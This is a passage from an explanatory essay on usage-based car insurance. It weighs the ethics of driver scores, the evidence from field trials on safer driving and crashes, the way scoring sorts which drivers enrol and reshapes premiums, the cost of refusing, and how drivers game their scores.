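| Fair exchange (economists) | Fair if the score tracks risk, the rules are clear, refusing costs nothing extra and the insurer shares the gain | Not an exchange, because there is no offer | Supports the discount but not the messages | Fair if similar unscored work is available |
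| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulative | Manipulative at sign-up | Manipulative if drivers can't tell why they get a message | Not manipulative |
| Misleading influence (Noggle) | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Depends on each message | Not manipulative if warnings are accurate |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Manipulative on a strict reading, but harmless | Manipulative | Manipulative if software keeps whatever works | Manipulative if the firm gives no reasons |
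| Pressure short of coercion | Disputed, especially if refusing brings a surcharge | Not manipulative, because there is no pressure | Manipulative if aimed at a driver's weakness | Manipulative on the broad version, not on Rudinow's |
| Power (Grant) | Legitimate if refusing leaves the old price | Illegitimate | Doubtful, even if the purpose is safety | Illegitimate if drivers depend on the shifts |
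| Value capture (Nguyen) | Possible harm, even with full consent | No capture, because drivers see no score | Greater risk, especially from streaks | Mainly a bad incentive, but drivers may start to judge themselves by the score |

Part of this disagreement is about values, and experiments can't settle whether a harmless streak counter should be called "manipulative". But many of the judgements depend on facts.

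Much of the case for scoring depends on whether it lowers the risk of a crash. If it doesn't, most of the gain that economists expect the insurer and the driver to share disappears, and nobody can justify an exaggerated warning by saying it saves lives. A programme that attracts drivers who were already careful may also look as if it made them careful, and it can raise the price for everyone who stays out.

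If drivers can raise their scores without driving better, the economists' bargain fails. Value capture also becomes more worrying, because a driver who cares only about her score of 95 has no reason to care how she gets it. Most of the verdicts on the hidden-sale and work-score programmes depend on whether people know about the scoring and can refuse it without unbearable consequences.

The consequence should also be proportionate to the conduct. A driver who loses $6 of her discount for a week of hard braking has little to complain about, even if one of the stops was for a pedestrian, but a delivery driver who loses a week's shifts over a stop like that has a lot to complain about.

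## Whether scored drivers drive more safely

Insurers have scored drivers since the early 2000s, but they can't easily tell from their own records whether scoring makes anyone drive more safely, because they have no driving data on customers who never enrol. The Pennsylvania trial avoided this problem by putting the app on every participant's phone before randomly choosing who would see a score.

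### The Pennsylvania trial

Ebert and colleagues recruited drivers in early 2024 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that offered $150 for joining a driving study. For six weeks, an app recorded their trips without giving them feedback. The researchers then randomly assigned the 1,449 drivers who had made enough trips to four groups for twelve weeks, and kept the app running for six weeks afterward.

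One group received no intervention. The standard group got weekly scores and tips on all four behaviours, roughly what an insurance app provides. Drivers in the other two groups worked on one behaviour at a time, with a weekly goal. A fixed rule picked the behaviour for one group, and drivers in the other picked their own. Everyone who got scores could also earn up to $100 for driving safely.

| During the twelve weeks | No scores | Four scores | Assigned goal | Chosen goal |
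|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety score | 76.2 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The scored groups sped 11 to 13% less, braked hard 16 to 21% less often and accelerated rapidly 16 to 25% less often than the drivers who got no scores. The effects were similar for men and women and across age and ethnic groups. The journal version, *A national randomized field experiment testing the impact of simulated usage-based insurance*, has since appeared in Accident Analysis & Prevention.

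The differences between the three scored groups were small enough to be due to chance. Some of these groups had a cartoon car that gained and lost luxuries, but the trial found no evidence that this game improved safety further.

Phone use didn't fall at all, probably because the score was too lenient on it. At the start, drivers had a phone in their hand for 6.3% of their driving time and were speeding for 4.0% of it, but their scores averaged about 93 for phone use and 71 for speeding. Only about a quarter of them tried to improve on phone use. Jeffrey Ebert, who led the trial, says in Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026) that the average driver was in effect getting an "A" and should have had a "C". If so, the score led drivers to believe that one of their most dangerous habits was fine.

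The unscored drivers averaged 8.8 hard brakes per 100 miles in the first six weeks and 9.7 in the next twelve, while the scored groups' averages fell by less than one. Roughly half the gap therefore comes from the unscored drivers braking hard more often. The change of season might explain this, or people may have driven gently at first because an app was watching and then forgotten about it. The comparison is fair either way, because drivers were assigned to groups at random. But if the second explanation is right, the scores worked partly by keeping drivers as careful as they were when the app was new.

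Every group had the app, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of being watched. Asking drivers wouldn't help much, because their impressions can be wrong. In the exit survey, 53% of those who weren't shown scores agreed that the programme had made them safer drivers, though their average safety score was 76.2 both before and during the twelve weeks.

The scored drivers also earned surprisingly little extra, on average only $2.67 more than the unscored drivers would have earned if the researchers had paid them on the same terms. So most of the bonus money probably went to people for driving as they would have driven anyway. The driver assumed in earlier sections would need $120 a year, or about $28 over twelve weeks, to make up for the time and effort of driving carefully, so she wouldn't have changed anything for $2.67. The people in the trial must have found careful driving easier than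 she does, overestimated what a better score would pay, or cared about something besides the money. Still, when asked what had helped their driving, 67% of them rated the chance to earn money as very or extremely helpful, compared with 54% for the weekly scores.

### Scores without money

Two other trials tried to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the payment, which the Pennsylvania trial couldn't do.

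*The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour* (2021), by the Melbourne transport researcher Mark Stevenson and colleagues, followed 174 drivers for 28 weeks. One group got a weekly text message summarising their driving, another got the same summary and lost money for risky driving above a threshold, and a control group got neither. Neither treatment reliably changed how likely drivers were to speed, brake hard or accelerate hard on a given trip. The group with money at stake did 2.6 points better than the controls on an overall score from 0 to 100. The standard group in Pennsylvania also gained 2.6 points, but the two scores use different formulas. With 174 drivers split three ways, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect of scores alone.

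*Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) covered more drivers but looked only at phone use. Its 2,020 participants were customers in Progressive's Snapshot programme. Progressive measured their phone use at the time but did not use it to set their prices, so only the trial's payments depended on it. For seven weeks, some drivers got a weekly notification comparing their phone use with that of similar customers, some were offered money, some got both, and a control group got neither.

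| What drivers got | Phone use against control, seconds per hour | Clearly different from no effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly comparison | −22 | No |
| Up to $50 at the end | −18 | No |
| Weekly comparison and up to $50 at the end | −38 | Yes |
| Weekly comparison and up to $7.15 a week, framed as a loss | −56 | Yes |
| Weekly comparison and up to $14.29 a week, framed as a loss | −42 | Yes |

The successful versions cut phone use by 15 to 21%. Delgado and colleagues conclude that the comparison and the delayed money changed behaviour only when combined.

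The comparison and the money may each have produced about half of the combined reduction, with each effect too small to show up clearly among the 330 or so drivers in a group. The separate reductions of 22 and 18 seconds add up to 40, close to the 38 seconds cut by drivers who got both. The researchers also found no reliable difference between drivers who got both and drivers who got only one. The evidence therefore doesn't show that feedback alone or money alone does nothing.

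The loss-framed versions closely resemble the tuned-message programme, except that psychologists did the tuning. The app told drivers to expect a payment each week and warned that they would lose it if they didn't keep their phone use low. It kept a running table of the money they had missed, and told those who fell short that the new week was a fresh start. The warnings were accurate, since drivers did lose the money, so Noggle might not object to them.

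Drivers who got this treatment cut their phone use by 18 seconds an hour more than those offered the same total at the end, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. It may also be due to the weekly payment rather than the wording. Doubling the amount didn't help. The trial doesn't show that loss warnings work better than a plain message.

Ride-hailing companies can test messages on people who aren't buying insurance. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), in *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, used sensor data from Uber drivers' trips. In a randomised experiment, telling drivers about their past driving improved it, especially among those who had been driving worst. Drivers also improved after warnings about low passenger ratings. Information seems to have worked here without a financial incentive, but a driver with low ratings may worry about losing work, as she would in the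 work-score programme, so there may have been an unstated one. Jin's text message to ride-company drivers had the same problem, because it mentioned suspension.

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a much bigger experiment on credit scores, with more than 400,000 Americans who had student loans. The lender emailed some of them to say that they could look up their FICO score, a widely used US credit score. Those people went on to pay late less often, and their scores rose. The effects were small but outlasted the year of emails. In a survey, people who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their score, which may explain the change.

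Nobody offered the borrowers a reward, but a good credit score already gets people cheaper loans, so the emails reminded them of an existing incentive. Scores with no consequences are hard to find outside a laboratory, so most of these experiments compare a new reward with no new reward.

Overconfidence is common among drivers too. Delgado and colleagues cite a finding that more than 80% of people think they drive better than average. An accurate score gives an overconfident driver useful information, and sending it is about as close to rational persuasion as an insurer gets. Overconfidence also explains why a generous score does harm. The borrowers learned that they were doing worse than they thought, whereas the Pennsylvania drivers saw a score of 93 and kept handling their phones.

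### When the payments stop

In the six weeks after the scores and the bonus ended in the Pennsylvania trial, the scored groups still averaged 78.9, 79.4 and 79.2, against 76.2 for the rest. This result goes against some psychologists' worry that payment drives out people's own motives, which would leave paid drivers less careful than drivers nobody had paid.

Differences on some of the separate measures became less certain. The standard group had 7.5 hard brakes per 100 miles against 9.2 for the unscored drivers. This gap was about as large in percentage terms as before, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, perhaps because six weeks yield less data than twelve. The improvement in the group that chose its own goals had faded a little more, and that group no longer differed clearly from the unscored drivers on a measure combining the rates of all four behaviours.

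Other studies were less encouraging. In Delgado and colleagues' phone trial, all the gains were gone in the 40 days or so after the payments ended. Cevolini and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which young drivers sped a little less while an insurance scheme rewarded them for it, then sped more again when the rewards stopped. The worst result comes from a study by Duncan Mortimer and others, which *FEEDBACK trial* (Stevenson, Mortimer and colleagues, 2023) cites as a warning. When the incentive was withdrawn, the whole improvement disappeared and drivers ended up worse than when they started, much like the day-care parents in Haifa.

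The Pennsylvania gains may have lasted because braking and phone use are different kinds of habit. A driver who has learned to leave a bigger gap has no particular reason to close it again, but her phone keeps buzzing after the payments end. This can't be the full explanation, because Ebert and colleagues mention another of their trials, a game with points and a leaderboard, in which reductions in phone use did last for weeks. People may also have had more time to form a habit in the Pennsylvania programme, which ran for twelve weeks, than in the phone trial whose gains did not last, which ran for seven.

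All of these follow-ups took place while drivers were still being monitored. In Pennsylvania, the app kept recording everyone during the last six weeks, and the drivers knew it. The results show how people drive without scores or payments while their data is still being collected, but an insurance customer may be able to delete the app once the rating period ends. Ebert and colleagues cite research on one large programme in which crash claims rose after monitoring stopped, but the customers had chosen to join, so the figure is hard to interpret.

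### What companies report

Companies that sell scoring have data on far more drivers than any trial, but their comparisons are weaker. Pinals, Kerin and colleagues studied 100,000 US drivers for their employer, Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which also supplied the Pennsylvania app. Their paper, *Motivating Safer Driving with Telematics*, compares each driver's first month in an insurance programme with the third.

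Among drivers who began with scores under 70, 63% of those who opened the app at least 20 times in the third month had improved, against 45% of those who never opened it. The frequent users in this group cut their speeding by 27%, their phone use by 20% and their hard braking by 9%. The company takes this as evidence that looking at the feedback makes people drive more safely.

Checking the app may improve driving, but the keen users were different from the start. In their first month, they handled their phones for 29 seconds per hour of driving, compared with 101 seconds for the low scorers who later ignored the app. The study also measured app visits and improvement in the same month. Drivers whose scores are rising have a good reason to keep looking at them, so the improvement could have caused the visits. Cevolini and colleagues found a similar link between app use and better driving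 among customers who got no reward, but the same doubt applies there.

Pinals and colleagues had no control group and no data from before drivers enrolled. About two thirds of the drivers opened the app five times or fewer in the third month. Fewer than half of these drivers had a better score than in the first month, whatever score they started with. The company does not advertise this result. The study does not clearly show that scoring improves driving in general.

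Feedback can't do much if nobody reads it. Cevolini and colleagues describe a study of 85 newly licensed teenagers near Washington, DC, whose parents could check their driving on a website. The parents seldom did, and the teenagers' driving didn't measurably change. In Pennsylvania, where the main scores came by text message, drivers looked at the more detailed weekly report in only 23% of weeks. Those who looked more often improved more, but this finding has the same two possible explanations as the company's result.

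A study of more than 100,000 customers at a US insurer, also described by Cevolini and colleagues, found that the average score rose from 62 in the first week to 68 in the twenty-sixth. But 15% of the customers left around weeks 11 and 12. If the worse drivers were the ones who left, the average would have risen even if nobody's driving had changed.

Swift (2026) reports in *Ageas motor head unconvinced telematics improves behaviour* that senior motor underwriters disagreed at a trade event in June about how much telematics affects driving. Remarks at a trade event aren't evidence, but they show that some people with a commercial reason to believe in the effect still doubt it. An insurer that doubts the effect can still profit from buying scores, because they help it sort customers by risk.

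### From gentler braking to fewer crashes

None of the trials above showed that scoring prevents crashes. In the exit survey, Ebert and colleagues asked drivers whether they had crashed in the previous 18 weeks. Of the 348 drivers without scores, 18 said they had (5.2%), as did 54 of the 1,031 drivers with scores (5.2%).

That result is hardly evidence that scoring fails. There were so few crashes that the data are compatible with any effect from halving the crash rate to raising it by half, and the first six of the 18 weeks came before scoring began. If scoring prevented one crash in twenty, so that 4.75% of scored drivers crashed compared with 5% of the others, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need roughly 116,000 drivers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No trial described here is close to that size.

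So any estimate has to rely on the events that the app records. Hard braking predicts crashes. Ebert and colleagues cite research in which unsafe drivers braked hard more than four times as often as safe ones. In another study they cite, drivers with high rates of harsh manoeuvres were 7% more likely to crash in the following month. Angelica Solutions, a company that analyses driving data, told the UK Parliament that one insurer's driving score strongly predicted claims across 1.2 billion miles of young people's driving. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is consistent with the other findings.

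A driving habit can predict crashes without causing them, though. Tesla's published collision formula illustrates what is at stake. It predicts 0.413 collisions per million miles for a driver whose hard-braking measure is 1 and whose other measures are zero. If she cuts her hard braking by a fifth, about what the best Pennsylvania groups managed, her measure drops to 0.8 and the prediction falls 4.5%, to 0.394. For a driver who starts at 2, the same proportional cut lowers the prediction by nearly 9%.

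Those figures assume that the whole link between hard braking and crashes is causal, which is surely too generous. Most hard braking is a sign of something else, such as following too closely or looking away from the road. If our driver responds to her score by hanging back from the car in front, she reduces the danger as well as the hard braking. If she only learns to press the pedal more softly, the danger is still there and she may hit something. If half of the link is causal, the reduction in crashes is about 2% for the driver who starts at 1 and 4.5% for the one who starts at 2. A few per cent fewer crashes seems a reasonable guess for drivers who respond as the Pennsylvania volunteers did, though the trials can't rule out no reduction at all.

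Ebert's estimate is at the optimistic end. According to Penn Medicine, he thinks the US could have 300,000 fewer crashes and 100,000 fewer injuries a year if everyone joined a programme like the one he tested. That is about 5% of each, since the US has more than six million crashes and two million injuries a year. The estimate assumes everyone would respond like the people who clicked on an advertisement containing the words "Be safer". Only 12% of the 17,663 customers Progressive invited to join the phone trial agreed.

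Phone use has a firmer connection with crashes, because a driver who is looking at a screen isn't looking at the road. Studies cited by Ebert and colleagues found that handling a phone multiplies the odds of a crash by between 2 and 12. In Delgado and colleagues' trial, the most successful treatment cut handheld phone use by 56 seconds per hour of driving, from an average of about 264. This reduction would prevent about 1.5% of crashes if handling a phone doubles the risk, and about 9% if it multiplies the risk by 12. The heaviest phone users, who presumably have the most to gain, didn't change their phone use.

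*Dangerous braking and distracted driving trump speeding as motor risks* (Visavadia, 2026) ranks those two habits above speeding, using data from only one insurer, Marshmallow. If the ranking is right, the Pennsylvania drivers improved on one of the two worst habits but not on the other. Better-designed scores might well do more than the trial's scores did.

A few studies have counted accidents directly. Cevolini and colleagues describe one from more than twenty years ago, in which researchers put data recorders in company vehicles and gave the drivers feedback but no insurance discount. Accidents fell by 20% overall compared with similar vehicles, though the reduction was statistically clear in only some of the fleets. The drivers' employers could presumably do more about a bad record than an insurer could, so the result may apply more to the work-score programme than to the open discount.

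The FEEDBACK trial in Australia is a more rigorous test. Stevenson and colleagues planned to enrol 3,610 drivers aged 18 to 20 in their first year with a provisional licence, and to use police-reported crashes as the main outcome. Half of the drivers see their scores and start with AU$120 in an account, losing AU$24 for each month they miss a personal target. The other half get neither the scores nor the account. *The FEEDBACK Trial*, the University of Melbourne's recruitment page, describes the trial as under way.

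The targets in that trial tighten as a driver improves, so that even careful drivers have something to aim for. A driver with a spotless first month loses AU$24 if a single week in the next month is merely good, while one with three terrible weeks in the first month can have two more in the next and lose nothing. This makes sense as a way of changing behaviour, because it puts the money where there is room to improve, but it would be hard to defend to careful drivers as a way of pricing insurance, because their past care makes them more likely to lose money.

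Even this trial can reliably detect only a large effect. If 5% of the young drivers without scores have a police-recorded crash, scoring would have to cut that rate by more than a third for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The trial could therefore find no difference even if scoring prevents one crash in twenty.

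## Who signs up, and what it costs to refuse

Scored customers may crash less than other customers even if scoring doesn't change how they drive, because drivers choose whether to enrol and careful drivers have more to gain from a score. Economists call this a selection effect, meaning a difference that comes from who joined a group and not from what happened to them there.

Take 1,000 drivers with ordinary policies. Half of them have 4 crashes per 100 driver-years and half have 12. Their insurer starts to offer scoring, and 200 safe drivers and 50 risky ones enrol:

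| | Safe drivers | Risky drivers | Crashes per 100 driver-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before scoring | 500 | 500 | 8.0 |
| Enrolled | 200 | 50 | 5.6 |
| Not enrolled | 300 | 450 | 8.8 |

The enrolled drivers now crash 36% less often than the rest, though nobody has changed how they drive.

Suppose a crash costs the insurer $10,000 and each group pays for its own crashes. Everyone used to pay $800 a year. Enrolled drivers now pay $560 and the others pay $880. A safe driver who refuses scoring still costs the insurer $400, but her premium has gone up by $80 because other safe drivers left her group. If 200 more safe drivers enrol, the two premiums become $489 and $1,055, and the price of refusing rises from $320 to $566. Each safe driver who enrols gives the rest a stronger reason to follow, a process economists call unravelling. If all the safe drivers enrolled, anyone who still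 refused would pay $1,200.

### Who enrols

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million customers of a large US insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016, while it was introducing scoring. New customers could plug a device into the car for up to six months. Those who did got an average discount of 4.6% for enrolling, then a lasting adjustment at renewal, based on their score, that averaged another 7% off. The insurer told them it recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but not how it used these to calculate the discount.

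In the three states the researchers examined most closely, about 15% of eligible customers took part. More than a quarter of those who started dropped out, nearly all of them during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. So drivers could choose whether to stay in the programme as well as whether to join.

In the six months after the device came out, drivers who had completed the programme made 22% fewer claims than drivers who had never enrolled. The fifth with the best scores made 60% fewer, and the fifth with the worst scores made 40% more. Some risky drivers had signed up, like the 50 in the example, and the score identified them.

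*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) covers 135,540 new customers of another US insurer, 30% of whom enrolled. This is the study of more than 100,000 customers that Cevolini and colleagues describe. Enrolled customers were 39 years old on average, against 49 for the others. Those who enrolled also had slightly worse ratings on the insurer's ordinary risk measure, which uses things like age and past claims, so they started with slightly higher premiums.

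The two findings are compatible, because Jin and Vasserman compared drivers who looked alike to the insurer. Where premiums depend on age, a careful 23-year-old has more to gain from a score than a careful 50-year-old. Soleymanian and colleagues found no significant correlation between the driving score and the ordinary risk measure. This supports the economists' claim that a score lets people avoid being priced by the average for their age.

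### Before and after the device comes out

Jin and Vasserman separated selection from changed behaviour by comparing drivers' claims during and after monitoring, which was temporary. If the enrolled drivers were simply safer people, their claim rate should have stayed about the same after the device was removed, but if the device had made them more careful, it should have risen. The researchers measured the change for each enrolled driver and subtracted the change among drivers who had never enrolled, to cancel out any trend affecting everyone.

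Enrolled drivers made 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car than afterwards. The device was there for only 142 days on average, so the researchers estimate that a full six months of monitoring would cut claims by about 30%. The measured difference was 0.009 claims per driver, or about one fewer claim for every 110 drivers. The gap between enrolled and other drivers in the first six months was 0.014 claims per driver. Changed driving accounts for about 64% of that gap, and the rest arises because safer drivers were more likely to enrol.

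These were liability claims, for crashes that were at least partly the driver's fault and harmed someone else. The other party usually has a reason to report such a crash, so Jin's worry that claims partly measure how often people report accidents matters less here.

The improvement did not return after the device was removed. In a smaller group followed for three years, enrolled drivers remained somewhat safer than the others, by about as much as selection would explain.

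The researchers had no claims records from before these customers joined the insurer, so they inferred the improvement from the later rise in claims. The 30% therefore leaves out any lasting improvement, though they looked for signs of learning, using drivers' past speeding violations, and found none. The estimate would be too high if people tended to enrol when they expected to drive unusually little for six months, such as a student who wouldn't need the car much until summer. The researchers could check only that enrolled and other drivers followed similar trends after monitoring ended. They also warn that people who refuse scoring may be less able to change, so scoring everyone would probably achieve less than 30%.

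### Which habits change

Soleymanian and colleagues had no claims data, but they had daily data on enrolled customers. The average score rose six points, and only a small part of that rise came from worse drivers leaving, because drivers still gained 4.6 points over their own first week.

Hard braking shows a bigger selection effect. Average hard brakes fell from 5.5 a day in the first week to fewer than 3 in the last, but drivers braked hard only about 0.6 fewer times a day than in their own first week. Much of the fall in the average seems to have come from the drivers who braked hard most often dropping out. The share is unclear because the paper also gives first-week averages of about 4 for every age group, which is inconsistent with an overall average of 5.5. The paper's headline result is a 21% reduction in hard braking, close to what the Pennsylvania trial found.

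Drivers improved mostly in the first three months and did not slip back while the device stayed in the car. They didn't drive fewer miles, although mileage was one of the main things the score measured. Soleymanian and colleagues suggest this is because braking gently is easier than driving less. This limits the claim that scores give people control over their premiums, since a driver with a long commute can control only part of hers.

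Drivers under 35 improved most, from about 62 points to 70, while drivers over 65 went from 65.7 to 66.4. Customers also improved more in states with no-fault insurance, where each driver's own insurer pays for injuries. Premiums are higher in those states, so the same percentage discount is worth more money. This suggests that the money improved driving more than feedback alone would have, though the states may differ in other ways.

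### Fatal crashes

Insurers launched scoring at different times in different states, and Reimers and Shiller used this to look for an effect on deaths. For each additional insurer that offered scoring in a state, the number of vehicles in fatal crashes fell by 1.6%. The average state had 2.9 programmes by 2014, which implies a total fall of 4.6%. About 9% of drivers were enrolled, according to surveys, so Reimers and Shiller concluded that enrolled drivers had roughly halved their risk.

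They also had to consider that some states might have been improving their roads at the same time. They looked separately at where a car crashed and where its owner had registered it, and still found the effect. Better lighting on Alabama's highways can't prevent an Alabama car from crashing in Texas, but an Alabama insurance programme might.

Still, it is hard to believe that scoring halves the risk of a fatal crash. Most insurers monitored people for only a few months, so many enrolled drivers had no device in the car at any given time. Jin and Vasserman cite an estimate that scored policies made up less than 4% of the market in 2014. With that figure, the same arithmetic implies that enrolling cut a driver's risk of a fatal crash by more than 100%, which is impossible. They also report that the pair's launch dates for the programme Jin and Vasserman studied were up to four years too early.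 *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), the pair's published version, still reports a meaningful effect on fatal crashes. This is some evidence that scoring saves lives, but not a usable estimate of how many.

The effect was concentrated in the first three years after a programme began. Reimers and Shiller take this to mean that people make an effort while an insurer is watching them but don't form safer habits.

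### Why the trial's gains lasted

In the Pennsylvania trial, drivers who had received scores and bonuses still drove better than the control group six weeks after the scores and bonuses stopped. But the insurer's customers went back to making more claims as soon as monitoring ended.

The results most likely differ because the two studies removed different things. The trial kept recording everyone, so it measured only the effect of adding scores and money to being watched. When the insurer's customers unplugged the device, they stopped being watched, stopped getting feedback and lost the chance to earn a bigger discount, all at once. Jin and Vasserman say they can't separate the effect of being observed from the effect of the money. If being observed causes much of the change in behaviour, both results make sense.

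The insurer's customers had also already earned their discount. They kept it for as long as they stayed, however they drove afterwards, so an economist would expect them to drive less carefully.

Other differences may matter too. The trial's result is about driving events, not claims. A driver might keep braking gently but go back to driving at night or when tired, which would raise her claims without changing her braking record. Follow-up lasted six weeks in the trial and at least a year at the insurer, so the trial's gains may not have had time to fade. The insurer's customers wanted cheaper insurance, and may have been less interested in becoming safer than the trial's volunteers were.

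An insurer that monitors drivers for six months and then grants a permanent discount is mostly paying for information about them, though it also gets six months of careful driving. To keep them careful, it would probably have to keep watching them, and being watched is what drivers who dislike monitoring object to.

### Who gained, and whether rivals should see the scores

Jin and Vasserman also built a model of how people choose insurers, cover and monitoring, and used it to simulate the same market without scoring. They found that the programme was worth $11.60 a year to the average customer and $7.90 to the insurer, and cost rival insurers $6.20. The total gain was $13.30 per driver, or 1.7% of the premium, averaged over a market in which few people enrolled. Without the safer driving, the gain would have been $4.80, because sorting drivers by risk mostly moves money between parties, as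 the defenders of scoring would expect.

The insurer doesn't have to pass on everything it learns. If a score shows that a driver is 30% safer than she looked, the insurer can keep her with a much smaller discount, because its rivals can't see the score. An obvious remedy is data portability, meaning that the driver's data can move with her to another insurer. Jin and Vasserman simulated a strong version of this, in which the insurer has to show its scores to rivals:

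| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Scores shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for enrolling | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Surcharge for refusing | 0% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Share of the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Insurer's yearly profit per driver | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Customers' yearly gain over actual prices | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

(The paper's text gives the surcharge in the last column as 0.8%.)

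If an insurer has to share its scores, rivals can poach its good drivers, so it spends less on getting people to enrol and fewer do. Jin and Vasserman conclude that a sharing rule would leave customers worse off. They suggest instead letting the insurer keep the data to itself for a while before it has to share, much like a patent.

But customers are worse off only compared with the middle column, which shows prices the insurer never charged. Compared with actual prices, they gain $2.20 under the sharing rule. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because the insurer in the last column is also freer to set prices than it really was. The sums are small in both comparisons.

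Even without a sharing rule, competition may have some of the same effect. Reimers and Shiller found that the first insurer to offer a scoring programme in a state earned 14% extra profit, but this fell to less than 1% once three or four rivals had programmes. In the states that Jin and Vasserman modelled, no rival offered scoring until late 2016, so their simulation describes an early stage of the market.

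Sharing scores between insurers also disadvantages drivers with low scores. A driver whose score raises her premium can now move to an insurer that has never seen it. If every insurer could see it, they might all charge her more because of one bad half-year.

### Have the ordinary pools unravelled?

The unravelling in the example didn't happen at the insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied. That insurer charged the same basic price to people who enrolled and people who declined, and it didn't raise that price when it introduced scoring, partly because some state regulators dislike any price increase. The insurer that Soleymanian and colleagues studied never charged anyone more for taking part, and its basic renewal prices didn't depend on whether a customer had enrolled.

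Jin and Vasserman argue that a large surcharge would have been unprofitable even without regulators. They estimate that drivers would give up $93 on average to avoid monitoring, so many customers would have moved to a rival that sold unscored cover at the old price. The most profitable surcharge in their simulation was 2.7%, or about $20 a year on the average liability premium.

In France, insurers lost interest in telematics before refusing it could become an issue for drivers. According to *The revolution that did not happen*, they experimented with it in the 2010s, concluded that basing prices on it wasn't profitable in the short or medium term, and kept their old business model. Moral and political reluctance played only a secondary role.

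None of this shows that pools are stable when many people enrol. If 3% of drivers leave the ordinary pool and are a fifth less risky than the rest, the average cost of those who remain rises by only 0.6%, or less than $5 a year, so there was little extra cost to pass on. If 20% leave, which is JD Power's recent figure for the US, the same gap in risk raises the average cost of the rest by about 4%, or roughly $40 on a $1,000 premium. That would be noticeable, but much less than the $566 in the example, which assumed that safe drivers enrol far more readily than risky ones. Jin and Vasserman decline to extend their results to much higher enrolment. PTOLEMUS's *Faster than Uber* (2025) counts 60 million customers in 59 countries, six times as many as in 2015, though PTOLEMUS is a consultancy that sells research on this market.

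Insurers can also remove the unscored option by choosing not to sell it, as at Root and Metromile. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance* (Loi, Hauser and Christen, 2020) cites reports that the US life insurer John Hancock intended to sell policies only to people who let it track their fitness.

### Whether refusing stays a free choice

In the earlier example, the safe driver who refuses scoring now pays $880 instead of $800. It is hard to say who has wronged her. The insurer only warned her about a price it had to charge, and the other drivers accepted an offer they liked. But she can no longer buy the $800 policy, and her price rises as more people accept the offer.

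Loi and colleagues think that governments have some reason to step in even when nobody has made a threat, because people who have given up their privacy are easier to coerce later. Once an insurer is scoring a driver, it can charge her more if she starts making late-night trips, which she could have done before enrolling without asking what they would cost. Other people can use the data too. Loi and colleagues imagine a jealous husband who finds out that his wife shares data with her insurer and demands to see it. If the app maps every trip, he could see everywhere she has driven. A driver can easily overlook these later risks when she is choosing between $560 and $880 on a screen.

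They also hold that a customer can be coerced even if she could have gone elsewhere. Suppose an insurer raises its unscored price only to get people's data, and she gives in because she is too busy to switch to a rival that still sells ordinary cover at the old price. They count this as coercion, which stretches the word, since she had a reasonable alternative. But they are right that "you can always switch" is a weaker defence than it sounds. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer passes up $284 a year by not moving to a cheaper insurer, three times what she would give up to avoid monitoring.

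*Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* distinguishes people who value privacy for its own sake from people who want to hide something, such as a risky driver who avoids a telematics device. When few people enrol, an insurer learns little from a refusal. When most careful drivers have enrolled, it has good grounds to treat a refusal as a sign of bad driving, and a careful driver who just wants to be left alone can prove it only by accepting the score. According to Jin and Vasserman, safer drivers also mind monitoring less, which makes the insurer's guess more accurate in general but more unfair to her.

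When refusing costs $20 or $40 a year, most people can refuse freely, and a driver who enrols has probably made a real choice. If it costs $566, her enrolment shows little more than that she couldn't afford to refuse. The cap on unscored premiums suggested earlier doesn't help here, because $880, $1,055 and even $1,200 are what unscored customers cost to insure.

To protect her, a regulator would have to limit the discount, which would take away an offer that hundreds of other drivers wanted. Loi and colleagues call this a freedom dilemma. A regulator could compromise by allowing discounts only for the amount that people save by driving better while an insurer scores them, and not for having been good risks all along. In the example, nobody drives any better, so everyone would go on paying $800. But careful drivers would then still be paying for careless ones, which is the unfairness that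 scoring was supposed to end.

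## How drivers game the score

Scoring ends that unfairness only if careful drivers get the high scores, and a driver can get a high score without being careful. Suppose our driver keeps losing points for hard braking. She could leave a longer gap to the car in front, which gives her time to brake gently. Her score then rises because she is driving more safely, as the insurer wanted.

She could also switch off her phone before a rush-hour trip across town and let a passenger's phone log it instead. That keeps a bad trip out of her score and endangers nobody, since she drives exactly as before. Or she could drive through amber lights whenever stopping would mean a hard brake, which could kill someone. Both are gaming, which means raising a score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure.

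Even harmless gaming costs money, because the insurer gives an unintended discount that other customers end up paying for. Some gaming also involves lying. The app in the Pennsylvania trial lets users change a trip from "driver" to "passenger" to correct mistakes, and a driver could use the same button to disown a bad trip. In that trial, Ebert and colleagues paid people $15 just for installing the app until they found that some had opened several accounts. After that, they paid only people who had driven at least four trips in the first week.

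### What changes once people know the rule

In data on past drivers, people who rarely brake hard may also rarely crash, so a model trained on that data will rate them as safe. Once money depends on hard braking, some tailgaters will avoid it by running amber lights, and the model will overrate them. Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem. It assumes that people change the data a model receives once they know it is being used to judge them.

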